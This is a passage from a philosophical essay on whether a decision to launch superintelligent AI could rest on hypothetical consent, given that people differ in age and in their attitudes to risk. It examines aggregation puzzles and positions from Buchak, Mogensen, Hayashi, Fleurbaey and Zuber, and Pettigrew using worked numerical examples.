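If most of the variation is between individuals, it matters a great deal who decides. AI developers are not a random sample of those who would bear the risk. Suppose a typical developer is a man of 30 who rates his maths at 9 out of 10. The coefficients from the Global Preference Survey imply that he would score about 0.7 standard deviations higher on risk tolerance than a woman of 60 in the same country who rates hers at 5. Falk and colleagues also found that risk-tolerant people are more likely to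 be self-employed, which may apply to founders of AI companies.

But at 30 he has more years of life at stake than most people, so if he thinks only of his own survival, he has more reason to be careful than a 60-year-old. On the other hand, he may expect a launch to bring him money or prestige that she would not share.

Developers may also see the risk itself differently. Weber and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs, unlike other managers, were too optimistic about the risks involved, but did not like risk any more than the others did. In another study they cite, managers distinguished sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and business risks, which they thought skill could reduce. Amodei makes a similar distinction when he objects to treating AI as a throw of the dice. He may well be right, but Weber and colleagues note that feeling in control makes a risk seem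 smaller whether or not the control is real.

Experts in the Delphi study gave several AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so expertise doesn't always make people optimistic. Members of the public might give a lower probability and still refuse the gamble, if they expect less benefit from AI or dislike risk more. An expert's estimate can help Ana judge how much risk she is being asked to accept, but the expert's willingness to accept that risk isn't evidence that she would accept it too.

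A developer's willingness to risk his own life also does not reliably predict whether he will risk other people's. In one study that Weber and colleagues review, managers' attitudes to risk depended on whether the money was their own or the company's.

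## Why many attitudes to risk do not add up to one

If no single person's attitude to risk can stand in for everyone's, a planner might average everyone's risk scores and give the resulting attitude to a representative person. But this representative may reject an option that everyone prefers, even when they all have the same attitude to risk.

### Two conditions on a spokesperson

Someone who speaks for a group should at least go along with its members when they all agree. This is the idea behind ex ante Pareto, the principle that if everyone prefers one gamble to another before the outcome is known, society should prefer it too. For example, with a 10% risk and a prize of 100 years, Ben, Carla and even the most cautious Ana in the earlier tables would all accept the gamble. Ex ante Pareto then implies that launching is better than never launching.

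The principle is doubtful when people are badly informed. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) therefore applies it only when everyone shares the same evidence, is rational, and judges options by their own welfare. He finds it very hard to reject under those conditions. People who appeal to hypothetical consent imagine roughly the same conditions, so they can't easily reject it either.

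Statewise dominance is the principle that if one option turns out better however the uncertainty is resolved, it should be preferred. Suppose Ben has one of two illnesses and doesn't know which. One drug would give him 10 years if he has the first illness and 20 if he has the second, while another would give him 12 or 22. The second drug is better whichever illness he has, so he should take it even if he doesn't know how likely each illness is. The principle also applies to choices for a group.

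### Preferred by everyone and sure to turn out worse

In 2020, the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that these two principles can conflict. As Cibinel (2022) describes the dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, anyone choosing for people with different attitudes to risk must sometimes take either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another.

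A medical example in Cibinel's later paper shows how the conflict arises. Two patients are moderately ill, each at a welfare level of 0. One medicine will cure one of them completely, raising her to 10, and do nothing for the other, and each has an even chance of being cured. A second medicine will bring both to 5. If the first medicine also gives each patient a side benefit worth 0.1, total welfare is 10.2 with the first medicine, whoever is cured, and 10 with the second. If both patients are cautious, they will prefer the second medicine, although a planner who adds up welfare is certain that it will turn out worse.

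A planner who dislikes inequality can reply that two half-cured patients are a better outcome than one cured and one ill. But if both patients love taking risks, they will prefer the first medicine, and she will have to override them. Whichever outcome a planner ranks higher by welfare alone, both patients could have reasonable attitudes to risk that lead them to prefer the other option. Cibinel concludes that we can't respect unanimous preferences and also judge outcomes by welfare alone.

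Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) gives a larger example. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. In both cases, welfare will be distributed much worse than before. If everyone has a good enough chance of being on the winning side, nobody's expected utility falls. A planner who considers only each person's expected utility will therefore judge the change harmless, despite knowing that both possible outcomes are catastrophic.

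Mogensen describes a version in which views about inequality don't help. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, are equally rich and benefit equally from money. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the planner must choose between two gambles.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
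| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

F gives Afryea one million for certain, while E gives her an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. E gives Beom-seok an 11% chance of one million, and F gives him a 10% chance of five million. These are the two choices in the Allais paradox, which Ben faced earlier with years of life instead of money.

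Mogensen gives both people the same aversion to risk but doesn't specify how much they value money. Suppose the value of a sum is the square root of its size in millions of dollars, and that both use Buchak's risk function $r(p)=p^2$. Her formula then gives

| | Gamble E | Gamble F |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea | $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times (\sqrt{5}-1) = 0.992$ | $1$ |
| Beom-seok | $0.11^2 \times 1 = 0.012$ | $0.1^2 \times \sqrt{5} = 0.022$ |

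so both prefer F. But for every ticket, E and F pay out the same two sums, and at most they swap who gets which. If it makes no moral difference which of two similar people gets the larger sum, E and F turn out equally well whatever the ticket.

If each person received $10 more from E, it would turn out better than F for every ticket. But E would still be worth only 0.993 to Afryea and 0.015 to Beom-seok, so both would still prefer F. Beom-seok would not change his mind until the extra sum reached about $100. The planner can choose E, which both of them reject, or F, which is sure to turn out worse.

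Afryea and Beom-seok don't disagree about anything here, and they have the same attitude to risk. Suppose a representative person with that attitude considers their total welfare. Without the extra $10, she values both gambles at 1.022, so she doesn't mind which one the planner picks. With the extra $10, she prefers E, although she is exactly as cautious as they are.

As Mogensen explains, the reason is the order in which one combines people's welfare and allows for risk. The representative person adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then allows for risk. Afryea and Beom-seok each allow for risk in their own prospects, and a planner who respects those judgments then combines the results. If people weight outcomes by their probabilities, the order doesn't matter. With $r(p)=p^2$ it does, because a risk to each of them may be no risk to their total welfare. Since consent is about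 each person's own prospects, an argument from consent has to use the second order.

Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes to risk strongly favours F. He points out that choosing F on these grounds is incompatible with consequentialism, the family of views on which what we ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. That isn't necessarily a reason to reject F. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) discuss a case in which two patients have an equal claim to one donated kidney. Many people think tossing a coin is better than just giving the kidney to one of them, although only one patient gets it either way. If they are right, we already care about more than who ends up with what.

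### When a cautious society gambles

Perhaps the planner could avoid this trouble by insisting that everyone follow expected utility theory. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, makes that assumption about individuals and society alike, and still finds a problem. He imposes two conditions:

- If everyone prefers one risky option to another, so does society (ex ante Pareto).
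- If everyone becomes more risk-averse, so does society.

Becoming more risk-averse, in this sense, means accepting fewer gambles in place of sure outcomes while ranking the sure outcomes the same way. Hayashi proves that the two conditions together make society's ranking of risky options identical to one individual's, even though both seem mild and the second is close to the least we could ask of a collective attitude to risk. Which individual it is may depend on how people rank sure outcomes, but it can't depend on how cautious anyone is. The representative person is therefore one actual person, and nobody else's attitude to risk affects society's ranking.

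The proof begins with a theorem from Harsanyi's 1955 paper, which Mongin and Pivato say became known as the Social Aggregation Theorem. If everyone follows expected utility theory and society obeys ex ante Pareto, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Society's ranking of sure outcomes then depends on how cautious people are.

Suppose one option gives Ben 100 years and his twin 16 for certain, and another gives them 50 years each for certain. If both value every year equally, their utilities sum to 116 and 100, so society prefers the unequal option. If both are cautious and their utility is the square root of years, the sums are 14 and about 14.1, so society prefers the equal one. Yet each twin still wants more years for himself, so his ranking of sure outcomes has not changed, and the second condition implies that society's ranking must not change either. There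 is no conflict if society counts only Ben's utility, since 100 years are better for him than 50 however cautious he is, but giving any weight to a second person brings the conflict back.

Giving up the second condition has strange results. Suppose a society must choose between giving the twins 100 and 16 years for certain and a gamble in which both get 52 years or both get 54. If it adds up the bold twins' utilities, it takes the sure option, because 116 is more than 104 or 108. If it adds up the cautious twins' utilities, it takes the gamble, because the gamble makes them more equal. Making everybody more cautious has therefore led society to prefer a risk it would have refused before.

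Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the problem. One is to let people's attitudes to risk affect how society ranks outcomes even when nothing is uncertain. The other is to stop treating those attitudes as tastes for which each person is responsible. An economist designing a tax might accept the second, but it is harder to combine with hypothetical consent, because an attitude that the planner has corrected may no longer be the person's own.

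### When there is nothing left to risk

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, ask how well off people with different attitudes to risk are. They prove that no answer can satisfy three principles: statewise dominance, respect for each person's own preferences between gambles (their version of Pareto), and the irrelevance of attitudes to risk when there is no risk. The third principle is the natural thought that once a gamble is over, how anyone feels about gambling no longer matters.

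The twins also illustrate the proof. A treatment gives a patient either 16 or 100 years of life, with equal chances, and the alternative is 54 years for certain. Ben values every year equally, so the treatment is worth 58 certain years to him and he takes it. His twin's utility is the square root of the number of years, so the treatment is worth only 49 certain years to him and he refuses it.

If Ben and his twin both had the treatment and got 16 years, they would be equally well off, because neither would face any more risk. The same is true if they both got 100. So the treatment leaves them equally well off whatever the result, and by statewise dominance it must be an equally good prospect for both. The certain 54 years are also equally good for both. But the treatment is better than 54 years for Ben and worse for his twin, which is a contradiction.

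One way to avoid the problem is to give up statewise dominance and judge each person's prospects by their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would value as much as the gamble. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this the least attractive option. They imagine a cautious person who will earn either 10,000 or 40,000 and a bold one who will earn either 9,000 or 37,000, with equal chances. The cautious person earns more in both cases. But if her utility is the square root of income and the bold person values all income equally, their certainty equivalents are 22,500 and 23,000, so she counts as worse off. By the same reasoning, a government might plan an education programme that makes the next generation less cautious but poorer whatever happens. Once people knew the outcome, they would want to cancel the programme in every case.

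Another option is to respect people's preferences only between sure outcomes, and assign everyone the same standard attitude to risk. This makes the planner consistent, but Fleurbaey and Zuber call it "quite disrespectful" unless there is a reason to distrust people's own attitudes. If the standard attitude is bold, the planner will greatly overestimate how well off cautious people are when they face large risks. For hypothetical consent, this option repeats the original problem, because it relies on an attitude to risk that somebody else supplied.

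The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk affect how well off people are even when there is no risk, by treating caution as a burden. After a successful launch, Ben and his twin might both have 100 good years, but the twin would count as worse off because he is more cautious. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this one of two reasonable solutions, the other being the standard attitude. Cibinel offers a counterexample. Suppose you care only about the welfare of someone in pain, who either loves risk and is in more pain or is cautious and in less. Surely you would want her to be in less pain, whatever her attitude to risk. Cibinel doesn't claim that this refutes the idea, but it does make it hard to believe that caution is a burden in itself.

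The contradiction appears only when we compare people, or possible populations, with different attitudes to risk. If everyone had the same known attitude and shared the same fate, a planner could follow that attitude without violating any of the three principles. The result therefore casts doubt on claims such as "a launch is as good for the cautious twin as it is for Ben", which a planner needs to weigh one twin's interests against the other's.

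In *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, Eden (2020) combines differing attitudes to risk without picking one. Economists often treat inequality as a lottery, much as Harsanyi's observer does, but this doesn't settle whose attitude to risk to use. Eden's method takes each person's certainty equivalent for the lottery, makes a new lottery from those amounts, and repeats the process.

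For example, suppose one person has 100 years and another has 16, and the twins judge this distribution as a lottery with equal chances of each. Ben's certainty equivalent is 58 years and his twin's is 49. For an equal-chance lottery between 58 and 49, their answers are 53.5 and 53.4, so they almost agree. After another round or two, both say the distribution is as good as giving everyone about 53.5 years.

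The method uses both attitudes to produce one number, but to do this it has to let attitudes to risk affect the value of a distribution in which nothing is uncertain. If both twins were bold, the same distribution would be worth 58 years each, and if both were cautious, it would be worth 49.

It is also unclear how to apply the procedure to the AI gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both twins die now and a 50% chance that both live 100 years. Neither outcome contains any inequality, so the procedure changes neither, and we still need an attitude to risk to weigh the two outcomes. We could instead start from what the gamble is worth to each of them, which is 50 years to Ben and 25 to his twin. The procedure turns these into about 37 years each. That is more than the 30 they have without AI, so the launch would go ahead even though the twin would refuse it.

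### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

People can want the same thing for reasons that can't all be right. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and it challenges the assumption made so far that a planner should respect unanimous preferences.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% risk that a launch would kill everyone. Carla thinks the risk is 95%, but she is seriously ill and has a year to live. With the 100-year prize, Ana would accept any risk up to 45% and Carla any risk up to 99%, so both want the launch. But if Carla is right about the risk, Ana is agreeing to a launch she would refuse if she knew the facts. Even if they settled on the average of their estimates, 48%, Ana would no longer agree.

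Unanimous opposition can be spurious too. Ana might expect AI to produce cures but refuse the launch because she thinks the risk is 80%, while Carla thinks the risk is tiny but refuses because she thinks AI will never cure anything. If Carla is right about the risk and Ana is right about the cures, both should want the launch. So a government couldn't treat a unanimous "no" as better evidence of informed agreement than a unanimous "yes".

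Different reasons can be compatible. If Ana and Carla both believed that the risk was 10%, Ana could accept it because she wants to live to 125 and Carla because she is dying. They would still agree if they told each other everything they knew. The problem arises when their beliefs contradict each other, and Cibinel reports that Mongin proposes rejecting ex ante Pareto in all such cases.

A defender of hypothetical consent can ask what people would agree to if they were well informed. This would avoid the problem if everyone could settle on the same probability. But when experts disagree, Ana and Carla may settle on different ones even if both are well informed, and a defender who gives them a single estimate has to explain where it came from.

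Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that attitudes to risk might also reflect different reasons. A cautious person may think mainly about threats and a bold one about opportunities. If that makes their agreement spurious, the planner has less reason to defer to it. But the case seems weaker than Mongin's, because contradictory beliefs about the risk can't both be true, while Ben and his twin can accept a 10% risk for different reasons without either being wrong.

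### Complaints about a risk someone would have refused

In his reply to Blessenohl, Cibinel keeps both principles but changes how we judge outcomes. He decides how to take attitudes to risk into account by looking at the complaints people could make. The two-person table is a good test of this idea.

If the planner chooses E, with the extra $10, and someone draws ticket 100, Afryea gets almost nothing. She can complain that the planner exposed her to a risk when she wanted the certain million. If the planner chooses F, the same ticket leaves Beom-seok with nothing. He is then about as poor as Afryea would be with E, but he preferred the gamble, so his complaint is weaker. If complaints matter, F can turn out better than E for ticket 100 even though it pays slightly less in total. F is then no longer sure to turn out worse, and the planner can give both Afryea and Beom-seok what they want.

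The reply works here only because the planner gives up the idea that swapping two similar people makes no difference. That seems reasonable, since it can matter whether someone lost a bet she chose or one that another person chose for her. For tickets 1 to 89, nobody's complaint makes F better, and both people are $10 poorer with F than with E. But the planner needs only one ticket for which F turns out better to escape the dilemma.

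Cibinel's later paper shows that every theory of this general kind has one of two problems if it respects unanimous attitudes to risk by counting something besides welfare. It either neglects welfare in at least one important way or gives some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. In the second case, a doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain might have to consider which of them dislikes gambling more, though that seems irrelevant to who should get the dose.

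In the AI gamble, at a 50% risk, the cautious twin could complain about a launch and Ben could complain about a ban. Comparing complaints can show why the planner should follow the twins when they agree, but here they disagree, so she also needs to know whose complaint is stronger.

### When everybody lives or dies together

In all of these conflicts between unanimity and outcomes, some people gain while others lose. One patient is cured while the other stays ill, or Afryea wins when Beom-seok loses. In the AI gamble, however, Ana, Ben and Carla either all gain or all die. Neither launching nor refusing is sure to turn out worse, so the planner can follow a unanimous preference for either without violating statewise dominance.

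The conflict can return when nobody knows who will benefit from AI. A safe launch might enrich either the young or the old, much as in the climate example. Ordinary deaths also come at different times for different people. Suppose half of those in Ben's position will live 10 more years and half will live 50, and nobody knows who is in which half. Cautious people with $r(p)=p^2$ consider this prospect only as good as 20 certain years, as Ben did earlier. If AI offered everyone exactly 25 years, all of them would accept, although in a large population the average is almost sure to fall from 30 years to 25. A planner who counted total years would have to override everyone's choice or accept the lower average.

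Hayashi's theorem is also less of a threat to the gamble in its simplest form. Hayashi notes that the argument still works if some goods are shared by everyone, as long as at least one is private. When people share a single fate, a planner can combine their attitudes without making anyone a dictator. Give each person's immediate death a value of 0 and her life after a successful launch a value of 1. If her break-even risk is $p_i^*$, her ordinary life then has a value of $1-p_i^*$. A weighted sum of these values gives the group a break-even risk of

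$$p_G^* = w_1p_1^* + w_2p_2^* + \dots + w_np_n^*,$$

where the weights add up to 1. If everyone accepts the launch, so does the group, and if everyone becomes more cautious, the group does too.

With the 100-year prize and equal weights, Ana's, Ben's and Carla's limits of 45%, 70% and 91% average 69%. But if Ana has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the group's limit is 52%. A planner could get any figure between Ana's limit and Carla's by choosing suitable weights. Harsanyi's theorem implies that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Using equal weights is a moral choice that people's attitudes to risk don't settle.

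Ex ante Pareto can't settle it either, because it applies only when people agree. For the people in the earlier table of age and caution combined, it supports a launch if the risk is below 21%, opposes one if the risk is above 91%, and does not apply in between. Adding more people can widen that range but not narrow it. With eight billion people, the range probably includes almost every risk anyone would seriously consider, since some people will be dying and willing to accept a high risk, while others will refuse even a very small one.

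People can resolve such disagreements by sharing the risk when money is at stake, but not when survival is. Hayashi describes a long line of economic research on a "representative agent", which assumes that people divide an uncertain total efficiently. In some of these models, the agent becomes almost indifferent to risk as the population grows, because each person bears less of any loss. A million people can split a loss of a million dollars and pay a dollar each. Bolder people can also take a larger share. The twins can't divide a failed launch in this way, because Ben can't take on part of his brother's risk of dying.

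Ben accepts a 50% risk and his twin refuses it. If their weights are equal, the group's limit is about 58%, so the group accepts. If the twin's weight were 0.9, the limit would be about 48%, and the group would refuse.

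## Removing the differences: a veil, a cautious default, or reasons anyone could have

At a 60% risk, Ana refuses the gamble and Carla accepts it because each knows her age. At a 50% risk, Ben accepts and his twin refuses because each knows how he feels about risk. If none of them knew their age or their attitude to risk, they would have no reason to disagree, and a defender of hypothetical consent could again speak of a single agreement.

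### A lottery over ages

Imagine that Ana, Ben and Carla must decide without knowing which of the three they are. Like Harsanyi's observer, each assumes an equal chance of being any of them. If they refuse the launch, each has an equal chance of 55, 30 or 9 more years. If they launch, each gets 100 more years with probability $1-p$ and otherwise dies now. All three then face the same choice between two gambles.

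Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why this might tell us something about fairness. A policy gives different outcomes to different people, much as a gamble gives one person different outcomes in different states of the world. Behind the veil, "I turn out to be Carla" is one of the possible states, so a rule for weighing bad luck against good luck becomes a rule for weighing the interests of the badly off against those of the well off.

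The chooser can't apply such a rule, though, if the veil also hides her attitude to risk. She may know every probability and how good every outcome would be, and still not know how much weight to give a chance of the worst outcome against a chance of the best. The theorist therefore has to choose an attitude for her. Harsanyi chose expected utility, Rawls chose maximin, and Buchak argues for something in between.

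The figures below, which are not Buchak's, show the highest risk the chooser would accept for the 100-year prize. The first column counts only the years a person has left. The second counts whole lifespans, so dying at 25 is worse than dying at 80.

| Attitude given to the chooser | Counting years left | Counting whole lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 69% | 69% |
| Extra weight on bad outcomes ($r=p^2$) | 54% | 40% |
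| Buchak's limit ($r=p^{2.585}$) | 49% | 32% |
| Maximin | 0% | 0% |

The choice of column makes no difference to a risk-neutral chooser, but it matters a lot to a cautious one. If only the years left count, the worst thing about refusing is that she may turn out to be Carla. With $r(p)=p^2$, she gives Carla's nine years five times the weight of Ana's 55, so life without AI looks poor to her. If whole lifespans count, the worst possibility is being Ana and dying in a failed launch, and caution is then a much stronger reason to refuse. (Someone who knows her own age gets the same answer either way, because the years she has already lived are part of every outcome.)

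The answer also depends on how many people there are of each age. Adding a second person like Ana to the group would lower the risk-neutral limit from 69% to 63%, while adding one like Carla instead would raise it to 74%. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak's choosers need information that an impartial veil should keep from them. This may be less of a problem for AI than for Rawls's question about principles of justice, since knowing how many people are 80 doesn't tell anyone that she is one of them. But it is still odd that the risk Ana supposedly agrees to depends on the ages of her neighbours.

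Buchak also assumes that people behind the veil care only about themselves. If Alice is happiest when Bob is happy, counting her concern would give Bob's interests too much weight. That is a good reason to leave out Ana's love for her grandmother, but a weaker reason to leave out Ana's wish that humanity should continue. Including that wish wouldn't count any living person's interests twice, and it could greatly lower the risk she would accept.

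### What Ana is told when the veil lifts

Suppose the risk is 47% and the chooser behind the veil counts only the years left. She launches even at Buchak's limit. Ana, if risk-neutral, would refuse any risk above 45%. Choosing behind the veil can therefore commit Ana to a launch she would find too dangerous, even though she is much bolder than the chooser. If the risk is 55%, the cautious chooser refuses, while Carla, with exactly the same attitude to risk, would accept anything up to 61%.

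Buchak describes two ways to justify the result to someone like Ana. One is to tell her that she would have chosen it herself without the knowledge that clouds her moral judgment, including who she is and how she feels about risk. The owner in Dworkin's painting example could object to this. Knowing that she is 25 might bias Ana's view of what is fair to Carla, but it doesn't cloud her view of what is good for herself, which she would know less about behind the veil.

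The other justification is that people have competing claims, and the policy takes Ana's interests into account as far as is fair, given that the less advantaged deserve special consideration. This gives Ana a reason. She might accept similar reasoning about hospital beds, and she can dispute it here by asking whether Carla, who has already lived 80 years, is less advantaged. But this justification doesn't rely on Ana having agreed to anything, even hypothetically.

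In Buchak's account, people are free to take larger risks with their own lives once the veil has lifted. A bold person therefore loses little under a cautious social rule, which makes the rule easier to accept. With superintelligence, Carla can't arrange a private launch if the group refuses one, and Ana can't opt out if the group accepts.

Buchak applies her veil only to policies whose results are certain, so using it to judge a launch means extending it to uncertain ones. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that this extension can lead to choices that everyone affected would reject, or that are sure to produce a worse distribution. Neither problem can arise in the simplest gamble, where either everyone lives or everyone dies.

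### Choosing for a stranger

Buchak bases her cautious attitude on how we choose for people whose wishes we don't know. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain. He is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would bring great relief from a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, because you shouldn't expose him to a risk you aren't sure he would take. Others could fairly criticise you for using heat even if it worked, and even if he would have picked it himself.

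Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known. If it isn't, the chooser should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is not reasonable in this sense. Her preferences may be consistent, but she gives too little weight to everything she misses. The "Buchak's limit" row above is a rough guide to where reasonable caution ends.

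Buchak doesn't treat other differences this way. If you are buying ice cream for someone and learn that most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy chocolate. But she thinks the fact that most people would choose heat for their own shoulder isn't enough to justify using it on your acquaintance when a sizeable minority would refuse it.

The reason is what you could say to him afterwards. If ice leaves him in moderate pain, you can fairly say that heat might have made it much worse, but "it might have been a spasm" is a weak excuse if heat leaves him in intense pain. Worse results need a stronger justification, so Buchak rejects a risk-neutral default. She also rejects maximin, because a person who ends up fairly well off is still owed some explanation if another choice would have been better for him.

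There is some evidence that people think this way. Buchak cites a 1993 study by Erik Nord in which people compared distributions of health. They gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, though most were much less cautious about their own health. This might help explain why Ana could take a dangerous drug herself and still refuse to let anyone give it to the whole world.

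When nobody knows people's attitudes to risk, the default gives limits of 21% for Ana, 37% for Ben and 61% for Carla. Ben and his twin now have the same limit, and no reasonable person can complain that the assumed attitude was too bold for them. But the default doesn't change anyone's stakes, so Ana and Carla still disagree about every risk between 21% and 61%.

The cautious default also leaves Ben with a complaint, because he would accept up to 70%. If he tells us this, the principle requires us to use his own attitude to risk, and he no longer has that complaint. A default may be the best we can do for infants and people who are unconscious, but we should ask most of the eight billion, because they can tell us their attitudes.

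### Which option is the cautious one?

Ice is the cautious choice because its worst result is milder than that of heat. But with AI, people can die early whether or not anyone launches it.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk, and two years of safety work would lower it to 5%. A woman of 88, Carla and Ana each have an 80% chance of living through a successful launch if it happens today. Waiting two years lowers the older woman's chance to 75%, because she has a 21% chance of dying in that time, but raises Carla's to 86% and Ana's to about 95%.

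If we count an early death as about equally bad whenever it comes in those two years, each woman has only two outcomes to consider. Everyone who follows Buchak's theory prefers a better chance of the better outcome, however cautious or bold she is. The cautious default therefore favours launching now for the woman of 88 and waiting for Carla and Ana. (Counting the extra months they live while waiting helps the case for delay slightly, but with the 100-year prize it changes nobody's answer here.)

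So caution matters a great deal when the alternative to a launch is an ordinary life of fairly predictable length, but much less when the alternative is a later launch, because waiting and launching are then both ways of trying to avoid the same bad outcome. "When in doubt, be cautious" is therefore not by itself a reason to delay or to hurry.

### From one stranger to a group

The Risk Principle covers decisions for one person, but a launch affects everyone. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, extends it to groups with an example of eight hikers roped together. The leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope or turn back, and she has no time to consult the others. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back,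 because the cautious deserve extra weight when a choice could cause serious harm.

He doesn't think cautious people should always get their way. He thinks a government may build nuclear reactors even though some people are reasonably cautious enough to reject them. He also thinks that Buchak's default ignores too much evidence. Her principle would forbid you to take a risk for an acquaintance even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that he would reject it. If a choice can't harm anyone, as when one traveller picks a city for two people's holiday, he sees nothing wrong with taking the bolder option.

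Pettigrew therefore suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, with more weight on the more cautious ones. If the twin's function counts twice as much as Ben's, the pair would accept a risk of up to 53%. They would refuse a 50% risk only if the twin's weight were more than four times Ben's. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight caution should get, so we can't use his rule to decide whether they should launch.

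Unlike us, the hikers also have a safe option, which is to turn back. Suppose one of them is seriously ill and the only medicine is in a hut at the summit. Then it is much less obvious that the leader should side with the three who want to go down. They would be avoiding a risk to themselves by leaving the sick hiker to die, and Carla could say the same about those who want to wait.

### When caution favours extinction

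Pettigrew uses this way of choosing to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to protect and improve humanity's long future. He imagines a donor who can support either a fund that makes human extinction slightly less likely or one that makes a painless extinction slightly more likely. He gives extinction within a century a probability of 1 in 100, a very long and happy future 1 in 100,000, and a very long and miserable future 1 in 10 million. The misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future, which is worth very little by comparison.

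Each fund can change the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. For a donor who maximises expected total welfare, preventing extinction is better by the equivalent of about a billion years of extremely happy human life. But if the donor has the risk function $r(p)=p^{1.5}$, which is less cautious than the twin's $p^2$, the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then outweighs the happy one, so the fund that promotes extinction ranks higher.

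Pettigrew argues that bolder donors should reach the same conclusion, because a donor should use the attitudes to risk of those affected instead of her own. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too.

The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction is, but some other changes can reverse it. With this risk function, it no longer holds if art, science and similar achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It can also fail if the donor's money makes a good future more likely relative to a bad one. Pettigrew takes no position on whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

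In the AI gamble, immediate death was the worst outcome. If lasting misery is also possible, a very cautious planner could prefer extinction to any chance of it. Her choice then depends on whether launching makes misery more or less likely. One of Pettigrew's examples of a miserable future is a small group enslaving everyone else, and a successful launch might either help that happen or prevent it.

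Ana, Ben and Carla would not agree to anything like this. Each could be as cautious as Buchak allows and still want to go on living, because each expects their own life to be worth living. The argument for extinction instead applies caution to the total welfare of everyone who might ever live.

### Groups, and people who may never exist

Mogensen objects to that step because he thinks respect for people's attitudes requires the opposite order, as it did for Afryea and Beom-seok. Pettigrew replied in 2023 that our choice of risk function is all we need to justify to the people affected. Morality may already determine how good the outcomes are, and the evidence how likely they are, so those people are entitled to a say only in how much weight bad outcomes get.

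Mogensen doesn't find this convincing. If you choose gamble E for Afryea and Beom-seok and explain that you applied their own risk function to their total welfare, both can reply that they wanted F. E and F also give the same total whatever happens, so you could have defended either gamble the same way with any risk function. It is hard to see, then, how their attitudes made any difference.

Mogensen's other objection concerns people who may never exist. He says that a person who is never born has no level of welfare, just as logic has no temperature. So if Afryea exists in only some outcomes of a gamble, the gamble's value to her is undefined and can't be adjusted for her attitude to risk.

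One response is to consider only what the gamble is worth to her if she exists. Mogensen uses an example from Timothy Luke Williamson to show how this can go wrong. The three states are equally likely. Each number measures how well a person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
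| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3. This means the same three people exist in states 2 and 3 of H, so the method first calculates what those two states together are worth to each person. With $r(p)=p^2$, Afryea's even chance of 10 or 0 is worth only 2.5, and so is Beom-seok's. Adding Csaba's 0.25 gives a total of 5.25. In G, states 2 and 3 contain different people, so the method evaluates them separately and gives each a total of 10. After a further allowance for risk across the possible populations, G is worth 6.67 and H is worth 4.56, so adding a life worth living lowers the gamble's value under this method.

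Another response is to defer only to the attitudes of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future. We may still have strong reasons to protect future generations, but those reasons can't come from what future generations would agree to.

This affects arguments made on behalf of future people, but not Ana, Ben or Carla, who exist whatever anyone decides. An opponent of launching might claim that future people would be cautious, and a supporter might claim that they would want the benefits of superintelligence. Both are describing the consent of people who may never exist, and whose existence may depend on the decision.

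Buchak is still developing her approach. In the abstract of a recent talk, Buchak (2026) describes a schema that gives different principles about taking risks for others, depending on how we fill it in. So someone could reject her cautious default and still accept the connection she sees between taking risks for others and distributing benefits among them.

### Reasons anyone in a position would have

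In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We can test a principle without a veil or a stranger, by looking at the positions people would be in if others followed it and asking what reasons anyone in those positions would have to object. Scanlon calls these generic reasons, and they don't depend on each person's actual wishes. For example, anyone who lives beside an airport has a reason to object to night flights, even if one particular resident enjoys the noise.

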